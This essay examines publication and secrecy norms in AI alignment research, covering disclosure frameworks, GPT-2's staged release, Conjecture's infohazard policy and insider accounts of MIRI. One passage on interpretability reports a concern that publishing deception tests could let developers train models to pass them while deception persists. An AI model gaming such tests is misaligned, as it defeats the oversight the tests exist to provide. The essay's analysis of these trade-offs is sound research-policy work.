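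The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore considered it one input to a publication policy and thought a result could be worth publishing even if it made misuse somewhat worse.

### Why computer security is a poor model

Computer scientists who discover a flaw in a program usually tell its developer privately, wait for a repair, and then publish. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) reported that several experts saw this as a potential model for other research. A researcher might hold a harmful result until a countermeasure was ready, or publish the result but withhold the code and training data. Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, thought suppressing a finding could make sense if it was hard to discover but easy to reproduce.

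Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the disclosure procedure used for software flaws would work as well for AI. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. New flaws are also easier to find than new scientific principles, so an attacker may well discover one without help. These conditions favour disclosure for software, but they may not hold for AI.

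Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe described a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The imitation worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software update can remove. Automatic detection is only a partial solution, since attackers can use a detector to discard the outputs it would catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

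The procedure fits alignment research even less well. Someone who finds a principle that might speed up AGI has no single developer to notify and no fix to wait for. The closest thing to a fix would be a solution to alignment, which might itself require the principle.

### When several people hold the same result

Suppose five groups independently discover the same result, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Any one group can release the result without the others' agreement, so the least cautious group decides for everybody, even if all of them are competent and mean well.

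Researchers who hold the same result can reduce the problem by talking to each other before publishing or by following a common rule. Shevlane and Dafoe recommended something similar when they rejected the familiar excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, the prediction comes true because they all believe it. They wanted researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

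A rule that gives every insider a veto, like the one for MIRI's closed retreats, creates the opposite problem. If five people each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless result, the same arithmetic gives a 41 per cent chance that it stays private. Because the most cautious person decides, such a rule protects against rash releases, but it also withholds many results that the group should have published.

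### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. Publish a result if

sB + e > c(1 − r)H

Here s is the chance that the result is sound, B is its benefit to safety if it is sound, and e is the value of having readers find its errors. On the other side, c is the chance that publication leads to capability spillover, r is the chance that others will soon find the result anyway, and H is the harm if spillover happens. B, e and H must be in the same units.

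Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Let s = 0.3, B = 4, e = 0.3, r = 0.5 and H = 100. The benefit of publishing is 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 = 1.5. If c is 0.02, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.0, and the group should publish. If c is 0.05, the expected harm rises to 2.5, and the group should keep the result private. The benefit and the expected harm are equal at c = 0.03.

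No group can measure c that precisely. Even a record of 100 similar publications would contain about two cases of spillover at the lower rate and five at the higher one, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Nobody has such a record, and spillover may take years to show. Past results might also be a poor guide to an important new one. In their 2023 post on publishing interpretability research, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought that a few findings account for most of the impact. If they are right, publishing five minor results without harm is little evidence that a major one is safe.

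The value of r is just as uncertain. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of infohazards disagreed about how long information theory would have taken to appear without Claude Shannon, who published it in 1948. One thought that nobody else was close to his central results, and contrasted them with the transistor, whose inventors feared that a university laboratory would invent it first. Another thought that engineers had only just begun to need such a theory because digital computers were new, and that somebody else would soon have produced its practical applications. If people cannot agree on r for a famous theory after 75 years, a research group is unlikely to estimate it well for a new idea of its own.

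Whether r belongs in the formula is also disputed. If r is only the chance that another group will publish, Shevlane and Dafoe would leave it out, and the cost at c = 0.02 becomes 2.0, which is more than the benefit. Alternatively, a group could keep r but apply it to the benefit as well as the cost, since whoever rediscovers the result will also rediscover its safety benefit. The benefit then falls to 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9, just below the cost of 1.0. Either change reverses the decision to publish, even though every estimate of danger stays the same.

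The formula still helps show what people disagree about. Two researchers who both call a result "risky" may have different values of c in mind, or may agree on c but disagree about how much outside readers would contribute. The formula can also expose an implausible estimate. If an unsound result cannot spill over, c = 0.05 with s = 0.3 implies that about one sound result in six would, which is a strong claim about abstract mathematics.

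### Logical induction

The clearest known case of MIRI checking a result for danger and then releasing it is logical induction, its theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the result on 12 September 2016, after MIRI had reportedly held it for about six months. Without a date for the discovery, that figure is hearsay, and even a documented six-month gap would include time spent writing the paper and checking the proofs. Salamon's recollection, which Soares quoted, is better evidence that MIRI worried about the result than that the worry delayed its release by any particular length of time.

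The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are mixed. Few people were working on the problem, so r was probably low over a period of months. But the algorithm was so inefficient that hardly anyone could have used it. Any danger lay in the idea behind it, which someone might have used to design a practical learning system.

Machine-learning researchers were still not using logical induction in 2018. This is some evidence that releasing it was safe, but not very strong, since the consequences Soares worried about might take five or ten years to appear. The benefit of publication came sooner, because outside mathematicians and philosophers could read the proofs and look for errors. Since c appears very small and e is clearly above zero, publishing looks right, and danger alone would hardly justify a long delay.

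### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI had to decide how much of GPT-2 to release. It feared that people would use the language model, which could write plausible text, to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news articles. It published its research but held back the trained weights of the larger versions. It called its plan to release them in stages "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term from computer security. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld the data but released the idea, because the public immediately learned that a larger model of a known kind could write this well.

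Other researchers soon tested how much the delay could achieve. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. A team at the University of Washington created Grover, a model that generates fake news, to study the threat and build defences. The team released the code but at first gave the weights of the larger models only to researchers who emailed to request them. It made those weights public several months later.

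As Shevlane and Dafoe recount, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that researchers therefore needed access to them. He favoured release either way, so it is unclear what evidence of danger would have led him to withhold a model.

OpenAI released the largest version in November 2019 and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. The students' replication shows that r was high for people with similar skills and computing power. But Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers should consider all wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Many of them could have used finished weights but not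 trained a model. OpenAI's delay may have hindered that group for about nine months, but it could do little about anyone able to learn from the paper.

The case supports partial release for a data hazard, where one file makes misuse easier and the owner can withhold it. It gives little guidance about an alignment theory, which has no equivalent of the weights to withhold, because explaining the theory gives the reader nearly all of it.

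### Interpretability

Interpretability research falls between these cases because its results are more practical than logical induction and, unlike GPT-2, it is done partly for safety. Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways such work could speed up AI development. It might lead directly to a better design, give someone else the idea for one, or provide tools that help engineers find faults in a model faster. In April 2023 they knew of no attempt to make networks easier to understand that had also made them more capable, but they knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that a main motivation was Anthropic's work on "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern in the text and continue it.

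On this evidence c was above zero, but the two papers do not show how much harm followed or whether their authors would have had the same idea anyway. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended choosing the audience according to how sensitive the result is. A researcher could show a fundamental insight to a few trusted people, post less sensitive work on a forum where many readers care about alignment, and send safe work to a conference. They thought that sharing another example of a known phenomenon carried very little risk, and that sharing a discovery that might change how engineers design or train networks carried much more.

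Hobbhahn and Chan also identified a danger unrelated to capabilities. If researchers publish every test for deception in AI systems, developers might train their models to pass those tests and miss other forms of deception. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested keeping some tests in reserve. A similar problem had appeared with Grover's detector of machine-written news. The fake articles that remained after it filtered out the easy cases were harder to detect. A result can therefore be worth withholding because it protects people only while others do not know it.

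Several researchers gave Hobbhahn and Chan their opinions, and they disagreed mainly about what to do when nobody can predict a result's indirect effects. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought it worth asking whether a result would directly help somebody improve capabilities, but too difficult and paralysing to trace what others might eventually build on a fundamental insight. Soares faced the same difficulty in 2018 and concluded that MIRI should delay publication. The uncertainty alone doesn't justify either position. Nanda wanted a large field that included academics, so he thought secrecy would do a lot of harm, whereas Soares had less use for a wide audience in MIRI's own work.

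Another contributor, Lucius Bushnaq, expected the danger to grow as the research succeeded. He thought that proper alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2, and that this knowledge would probably reveal how to build much stronger systems. On this view, interpretability had not led to capability gains in 2023 only because it was still weak. Stephen Casper, then at MIT, suggested that researchers should often avoid work that was too risky to publish, rather than do it and keep it secret.

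A comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* questioned whether success would take the form of an insight. The commenter compared interpretability to software libraries, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small corrections. Good public tools might bring forward AI capabilities by six months over five years, but the commenter preferred that outcome if it meant everybody could examine their models. The discoverers of a theoretical insight can apply it in private, but most of the benefit of a tool like this exists only if people outside the group can use it.

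In practice, much of the field has worked in public. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared research agenda. Its authors include Nanda, Bushnaq and Casper, along with others from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and independent safety groups. Bushnaq could sign it without changing his mind, since he expected serious danger only after a breakthrough, and a list of unsolved problems is not one. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also argued that interpretability can help scientists understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins. Neither the formula nor Shevlane and Dafoe's framework counts this benefit of open work. But whether c is still low depends on what the tools can do now, so the judgements of 2023 need revising whenever the tools improve.

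### Millidge's four conditions

The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a much stricter test for withholding results in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). He argued that people should call something infohazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence that it meets four conditions. He accepted that real hazards exist, such as a new technique that makes training a hundred times faster. But he complained that people rarely test the ideas they keep secret or search the literature for them. When others eventually told him their supposedly dangerous ideas, he often found that they had reinvented something that had been public for years, with mixed evidence that it worked. He also thought that secrecy norms gave people social reasons to exaggerate.

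Here is how the three cases fare under his conditions:

| Condition | Logical induction | GPT-2 | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | No evidence of it | Yes | Uncertain; it motivated two later papers |
| Works on real machine-learning systems at scale | No | Yes | The finding concerns real models, but any gain from it is uncertain |
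| Not already reasonably well known in the field | Met | Partly; the method was known but the weights were private | Met before publication |
| Has no safety implications and is purely about capabilities | No | Mostly | No |

Only GPT-2 comes close to meeting Millidge's conditions. His last condition excludes nearly all alignment research, since people do that research for its implications for safety. MIRI's dilemma concerned results that might help both alignment and capabilities. Under this condition, such results would never count as hazards, however large the capability gain. Someone who accepts the rest of his argument could replace this condition with a comparison of the two effects, but would then have to estimate the quantities in the formula again.

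The requirement for evidence at scale is a particular problem for theoretical work, because one part of a new approach to AI may do nothing impressive until researchers have found the other parts. For example, MIRI was looking for a replacement for gradient descent, and an early step towards one would probably have performed worse than existing methods. Under Millidge's test, MIRI should have discussed each step openly until a large experiment showed that the approach worked, and by then its competitors would have known most of it. MIRI's own default would have kept the same steps private even if the approach was never going to work, so nobody outside could have pointed out why it would fail.

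## How secrecy norms work inside research groups

A group that keeps its research private still has to decide which of its members may know about it. Limiting the work to a few people prevents the others from leaking it, but also from pointing out mistakes. Soares's 2018 announcement did not include rules for this, but another alignment organisation later published its rules.

### Conjecture's written policy

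Conjecture, an AI alignment company founded in London in 2022, wrote a secrecy policy in its first few months. It published the policy as *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) so that outsiders could hold the company to it and other organisations could adopt something similar. People at the company had previously found it hard to contain sensitive results at EleutherAI, an open-source research community.

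Conjecture's policy covers only information that would bring AGI sooner, and it explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Staff must not leak code, techniques or theories that help people train neural networks faster. They also may not reveal that Conjecture has used a published method to speed up training, or is even interested in doing so, because that would draw attention to the method, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

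Every project has one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to widen access |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Every project member and the company's "infohazard coordinator" must agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as the company's staff or another alignment organisation | Every project member must agree, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve, to make it public |
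| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and the company assumes that it can never take the information back |

When a project starts, its leader and the coordinator discuss what information it covers, what form that information already exists in, who knows it and who should. Then they choose a level of secrecy. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start out secret.

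Each secret or private project has an "access document", which records who knows about it and which details they may share more widely. A member who wants to bring another person into a secret project consults the project leader and then tells everyone named in the document. If somebody objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto a newcomer whom all the members want.

Conjecture justified these restrictions with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is only 74 per cent. The company therefore expected a secret to leak if everyone there knew it.

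The company prefers to restrict whole projects and code repositories, including their harmless parts, because individual ideas are hard to keep track of. Under its policy, staff should also share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, because written material spreads and leaves traces. But colleagues can't go back a year later and check an argument that was only spoken.

Employees and interns sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers. The coordinator judges whether a leak was deliberate and must explain the decision to the people who know the secret. If the coordinator is the suspect, a deputy decides. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, especially in the first months. To deter leaks between organisations, it relied mainly on the damage to a leaker's reputation, which would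 not recover in such a small field. It designed the rules to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to later policies.

Under these rules, making a project secret is much easier than releasing it, because one person can start the process of hiding it and any one member can stop publication. Giving every insider a veto biases the group towards caution.

Little is publicly known about how the policy worked in practice. The company planned to discuss it with staff every quarter and to write better guidance on choosing levels after trying it for a few months. It later said that many groups had expressed support but none had publicly committed to a similar policy. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, a page on the company's website, contains a slightly shorter version of the rules. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the leadership could abandon the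 policy whenever it liked, and that Leahy had already gone from championing open research to running one of the most restrictive organisations in the field. The nondisclosure agreements would not prevent such a change, because they bind employees and not the company's future choices. One reader objected that, apart from a few examples, the document explained whom to consult about a possible hazard but not how to recognise one. Another expected that a busy coordinator would delay projects by months.

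### Millidge's account of the incentives

Conjecture says in its secrecy policy that access to a secret is not a sign of social status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior engineer does not. Beren Millidge, who had worked at the company, reported that access to secrets does become a mark of rank inside organisations, though he did not say which ones. He wrote this in the 2023 post where he proposed the four conditions for calling something infohazardous.

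He explained this as a chain of causes that begins with a claim nobody can check. Critics cannot find the flaw in an idea they are not allowed to hear, and the researcher who had the idea often doesn't look for one. A proper literature search is tedious and seems a waste of time if the researcher doesn't intend to pursue the idea. Colleagues may also disapprove of an experiment meant to find out whether something makes AI more powerful.

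Researchers who say they have an idea too dangerous to share earn respect, because the claim implies that they are clever enough to have had a powerful idea and responsible enough to keep quiet about it. Since nobody can show that such a claim is wrong, people will make too many of them. Most of the ideas would fail if anyone tried them, but nobody does, so the group never learns this. Its members come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to find, which makes the next claim more credible.

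Millidge's main evidence was that many of the secrets people confided in him were already in the published literature. He found this unsurprising because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so somebody has usually tried a simple idea already. Failures are also hard to publish, so an idea missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

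He gave no count of these cases, and harmless ideas are probably overrepresented among them, because people with dangerous ideas had more reason not to tell him. But reinvention is the easiest of these errors to prevent. A group could require a researcher to search published papers before it accepts a claim of hazard, since the search wouldn't reveal the idea to anyone.

A group may also have good reason to label some harmless ideas as hazards. Suppose that 10 of its 1,000 ideas are dangerous, and that it labels 9 of those as hazards along with a fifth of the 990 harmless ones. It then has 207 secrets, of which about 4 per cent are dangerous. If leaking a dangerous idea would be disastrous and keeping a harmless one secret does little harm, the group might accept those numbers. Millidge complains that the group would never learn these numbers, and so could not tell whether it was hiding 198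 harmless ideas or 20.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher interested in what neuroscience implies for AI, accepted Millidge's description of his own experience but disputed the four conditions as a general rule. He thought the question was what to say, to whom and in what setting, and that asking whether an idea was hazardous in itself made little sense. An unknown person who correctly names the next big advance in AI does little harm, because people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. The same idea could be dangerous in a keynote at a major conference or as code that anyone can run.

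Byrnes also rejected the requirement that an idea already work at scale. He compared current AI systems to aeroplanes and a future kind of AI to a rocket that nobody has built. Inventing rocket fuel would be progress towards the rocket but would not make any aeroplane fly better. He suspected that obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models did nothing impressive were doing the most hazardous AI research of the time. If capabilities researchers would publish an idea anyway, he suggested working on something else until they did, which would lose little if the idea turned out to be wrong.

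That last argument works for an idea the researcher puts aside, but not for one a group keeps building on in private, because a mistake then wastes more time the longer it goes unnoticed. Byrnes's reply also leaves most of Millidge's chain of incentives in place. A person can gain status from an untested claim about rocket fuel as easily as from one about aeroplanes, and if the claim is wrong, it takes longer for anyone to find out.

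Byrnes thought he and Millidge disagreed partly because they had worked in different places. Millidge had been closer to mainstream machine learning, at a company that, as Byrnes understood it, wanted to be ahead of everybody in some aspects of capabilities. Researchers in that setting can check a large literature to see whether an idea is old. Abstract theories of agents have fewer predecessors, so reinvention may be rarer there, but it is also harder to expose a bad idea by experiment. Millidge presented his post as a warning about failures he had personally observed, so it is good evidence that they happen but weak evidence of how often.

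### Taylor's account of MIRI

Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, gave another insider's account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality). She worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and her account concerns the period when MIRI began to keep its exploratory work private. Because she left before the November 2018 announcement, her account is not direct evidence of how the announced policy operated.

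Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive after its leaders started to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. By her account, researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. In a follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she identified the executive as Soares.

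She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because serious discussion of the question among rationalists (the community around LessWrong) would supposedly make it arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. In the follow-up she complained that MIRI constantly encouraged her to consider the harm that publishing might do, but not the benefits of publishing or the harm of concealment. She argued that staff and donors could not evaluate MIRI's claims because the information they needed was withheld as supposedly dangerous, and that they also lacked the information to judge whether it was dangerous.

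Taylor thought secret knowledge could sometimes be checked. She noted that mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used secret methods to win public contests. She objected that people at MIRI who seemed to claim such knowledge did not use it to win bets or to persuade those who disagreed.

In the comments on *Occupational Infohazards*, Soares wrote that many of Taylor's claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and warned that his memory was fallible. As he recalled it, the researchers themselves had asked to do closed work. They then debated whether a project leader could keep the results, the direction of the research and even the list of participants private. He wanted them to stop worrying about privacy and get on with their research, so he told them to come to him if they had trouble. He said that only the defaults had changed and that Taylor remained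 completely free to publicise her own work with his support.

Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from above. She had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it as a result. The two accounts agree that closed projects existed, that their members did not have to reveal themselves, and that Soares acted as a go-between, but they differ on whether silence was compulsory. Soares also mentioned in passing that MIRI adopted nondisclosure by default while Taylor was there, which suggests that researchers worked under some version of the rule about a year before the public heard of it.

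Other readers disagreed about how unusual this was. One pointed out that people with security clearances routinely cannot discuss projects with their own teammates, or even admit that some projects exist. Taylor replied that the rule protected very little, because knowing that a colleague had a secret project would not help anyone learn how to build AI. MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was, as Conjecture's policy does. Another reader had the impression that many MIRI researchers preferred to say nothing because they then didn't have to work out what they were allowed to say. A more critical commenter advised against relying on Taylor's paraphrases, since several people remembered their conversations with her quite differently.

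Taylor recalled that in one of those disputed conversations, Soares told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already out there, refused on safety grounds to explain further, and encouraged her to work it out for herself. She took this to mean that he knew of a workable design. Soares denied having had one or meaning to imply that he did. He remembered saying in exasperation, during an argument about timelines, that for all anyone knew the missing insights had already been published. He thought she might also have misunderstood an exercise he often recommended, in which researchers try to sketch a program for a safe AI, ignoring limits on computing power, to find out exactly where they get stuck. Taylor then added his explanation to her post. No one can now establish who said what, but in a group where people freely explain what they know, she could have asked to see the design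 and learned that there wasn't one.

### A later team at MIRI

Thomas Kwa's small theoretical team worked at MIRI in 2022 and 2023, well after the announcement. Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about how intelligence works even from this team, which he was mentoring, because they were close to capabilities insights. Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but he thought good researchers could manage without them and the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Kwa thought the team's lack of progress was a reason to share more, because a stuck team's ideas were probably not very dangerous and it had more to gain from its mentor's help.

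Bird Concept compared the arrangement to the Manhattan Project, where General Leslie Groves wanted each scientist to see only one piece of the work. Kwa thought his position was different because nobody had given his team a well-defined piece. The team had to solve part of the problem from scratch, without the ideas that were supposed to guide it.

The team eventually described its work to a researcher outside the project, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries that others had missed. Seeing this took someone who had not already accepted the project's premise, but it did not require knowing a secret theory.

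The team was also inexperienced, and Soares met its members for only about one week in six. He said he had agreed to mentor them reluctantly and had warned them he would have little time for them. Jeremy Gillen, another member, considered the secrecy requirements "basically reasonable" and valued the mentoring highly, but estimated that poor communication with Soares had made the project take about twice as long. Peter Barnett thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising. Much of that loss came from poor management rather than the secrecy rules, because Soares could have told them the work was unpromising without revealing any dangerous idea.

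### Withheld reasons in biosecurity

Biosecurity researchers face a similar problem, although some of their hazards are much easier to identify, such as information that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, describes a field in which senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss and cannot always correct a junior colleague without revealing more. Newcomers therefore adopt senior people's priorities without knowing the reasons for them.

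A biosecurity researcher quoted in the post complained that junior colleagues concentrate on a few approved projects, chiefly protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and neglect other promising defences. The post estimates that one such project, supplying powered respirators to 1 per cent of the world's population (80 million people), would cost $40 billion at $500 each, before storage. The respirators last about five years, so replacing them would cost about $8 billion a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a pandemic is to be bad enough to need them and how well they would work in one. People in the field are reluctant to discuss those details, so a newcomer can check the cost calculation but not whether the project deserves priority.

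Advocates who advise governments have the same problem. According to a mentor of the post's author, these advocates cannot fully explain why they recommend a policy, which has made other experts suspicious.

The post suggests three remedies. A manual could explain what not to share, so that people stop avoiding safe subjects out of uncertainty. A hotline could let newcomers send quick questions to a trusted person. Conjecture's coordinator does roughly this for a single company. A restricted online forum would let vetted people discuss sensitive matters and criticise one another's reasoning. The manual and the hotline would help people decide what they may say, but only the forum would let newcomers hear the reasons for the field's priorities, and only if its gatekeepers admitted them.

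A grantmaker who ran the biosecurity programme at Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation, replied that hazards explained only part of the secrecy. Organisations also stay silent because explaining their work takes time and might damage relations with prospective donors or attract bad publicity. The grantmaker thought these obstacles were easier to remove, and that the field could openly compare strategies that do not depend on details of possible attacks. MIRI also had several reasons for privacy unrelated to danger. If people attribute all of a group's silence to hazards, they may overlook information it could safely share.

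### Secrecy towards the public and secrecy between colleagues

A group can keep its work from the public while its members discuss it freely. They can check each other's proofs, notice duplicated work and report failed experiments. They are less likely to notice a mistake that all of them make. People who joined because they found the group's basic approach convincing find it harder to doubt, and may not know that another field has already tried it. Millidge's reinvented ideas are errors of this kind, and so is the weakness an outsider found in the premise of Kwa's project.

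Secrecy within a group also lets through mistakes that a colleague would have caught. Two projects can duplicate each other or rely on contradictory assumptions without anyone noticing, unless the one person who knows about both has the time and skill to compare them. Conjecture acknowledged these problems in its policy, which listed oversight, coherence and avoiding duplicate work among the reasons for sharing information. It even described 99 per cent of ideas as "brain food", whose whole value comes from being shared. Newcomers to biosecurity face a narrower restriction, since they can see the priorities but not the reasons for them, so the errors most likely to survive there are in the choice of priorities.

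As more people learn a secret, both the risk of a leak and the chance that someone finds a mistake increase. The table below uses Conjecture's middle assumption, that each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret. It also uses an invented figure, a 20 per cent chance that each colleague other than the author notices a particular mistake.

| People who know | Chance that nobody leaks | Chance that a colleague notices the mistake |
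|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 87% |
| 30 | 21% | Over 99% |

Most of the benefit of checking comes from the first few colleagues, while the risk of a leak keeps growing, which favours circles of moderate size. But the figures in the last column hold only if people notice mistakes independently. If all 30 share the same blind spot, the chance that any of them catches the mistake is close to zero, and one sceptical outsider would be more useful than another 20 colleagues.

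Soares's argument that privacy frees researchers to think supports keeping research from the public, but it counts against keeping it from colleagues. The people who praised MIRI's closed retreats had been able to discuss ideas there that they would not yet have shared publicly. A rule against asking colleagues about their work would take that freedom away.

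## What outsiders need in order to judge a research claim

Colleagues inside a closed group can catch some of its mistakes, but a donor or prospective recruit also wants to hear from somebody who doesn't work there. To help, that person needs access to the work, the competence to judge it and the willingness to spend time on it. The researchers then have to respond to any problem the outsider raises, by fixing it or explaining why it isn't one.

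The philosopher of science Helen Longino set out similar conditions for a whole scientific community. She argued that criticism improves a community's knowledge only if there are recognised places to publish it, members change their views in response, they share some public standards for judging arguments, and they listen to qualified critics whatever their status. She could largely assume that critics could see the research, because scientists publish. Her point about shared standards matters for MIRI because two competent people can read the same theorem and disagree about whether proving it was an achievement.

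Nondisclosure takes away access, and without access outsiders can't use their competence or time to judge a claim. But the policy reduced scrutiny less if hardly anyone competent was reading MIRI's papers anyway. The fullest evidence on this question comes from a review that a funder organised two years before the policy.

### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, had long found the institute's research hard to assess. MIRI's subjects often fell outside any academic field, so few people clearly had the right background to judge the work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy from the previous 18 months. It asked for work by newer staff to learn what an additional researcher might contribute.

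Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned external reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

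| Result | Subject | Who reviewed it | Technical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection | How a proof-checking system can reason about systems like itself | Two advisers, one external reviewer | Impressive |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | Two advisers, two external reviewers | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Probabilities for mathematical statements that respect the logical links between them | Two advisers, two external reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
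| Learning with unbounded delays | Predicting outcomes that arrive later and later | Two advisers, two external reviewers | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | A theory that both respects logical links and learns from patterns | Dewey and Christiano | None published |

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. One summary of their discussion compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would be much more productive.

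Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It still made a grant partly because it doubted its own verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest of the four advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and to compensate its senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

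### How well the reviewers could judge the work

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) lets readers see how the reviewers of three finished papers reached their verdicts. The reviewers had the papers in front of them but still found the relevant expertise scarce. The external reviewer of the reflection paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. This reviewer called the results an important milestone, though MIRI had not yet tried the method on a realistic piece of software. Both advisers who reviewed the paper said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit. They could say more about its relevance, and both doubted that practical AI systems would run into the problem it addressed.

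The two external reviewers of the paper on unbounded delays disagreed about the existing literature. One knew of no other paper on the subject. The other listed several and pointed out that two already had theorems covering delays that grow without limit, although neither contained MIRI's exact result. The reviewers also disagreed about how hard the result was. One thought an expert could replicate it in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive it in "a day or two". A donor who saw only one of these reviews would have been misled about how settled the experts' opinion was.

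The reviewer who knew the literature also found errors in the main proof. The proof relied on a formula that limits the chance that a random total reaches some number M, and the formula holds only if M is fixed in advance. At one step, the proof used a value for M that depended on chance. The reviewer gave an extreme case to show the mistake: if M can be the random total itself, the total is certain to reach M, whatever limit the formula gives. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort and suggested a fix for this step.

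Soares (2016) responded for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answering 24 passages from the reviews one by one. He agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper, confirmed two assumptions the reviewer had questioned, and MIRI added her clarifications to the paper. Soares did not separately discuss the step with the random value. He rejected some other criticisms, including the same reviewer's question about why MIRI hadn't used a simple standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to defeat that method. Because the paper, the review and the reply are all public, a third person can check who was right.

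Shared standards were harder to find. Reviewers complained that the algorithm for inductive coherence was hopelessly slow, because its running time grew as an exponential of an exponential. Soares replied that existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so he considered a computable one progress. Neither side had made a mathematical error, but the reviewers were judging the work as an algorithm while Soares was defending it as a step towards a concept.

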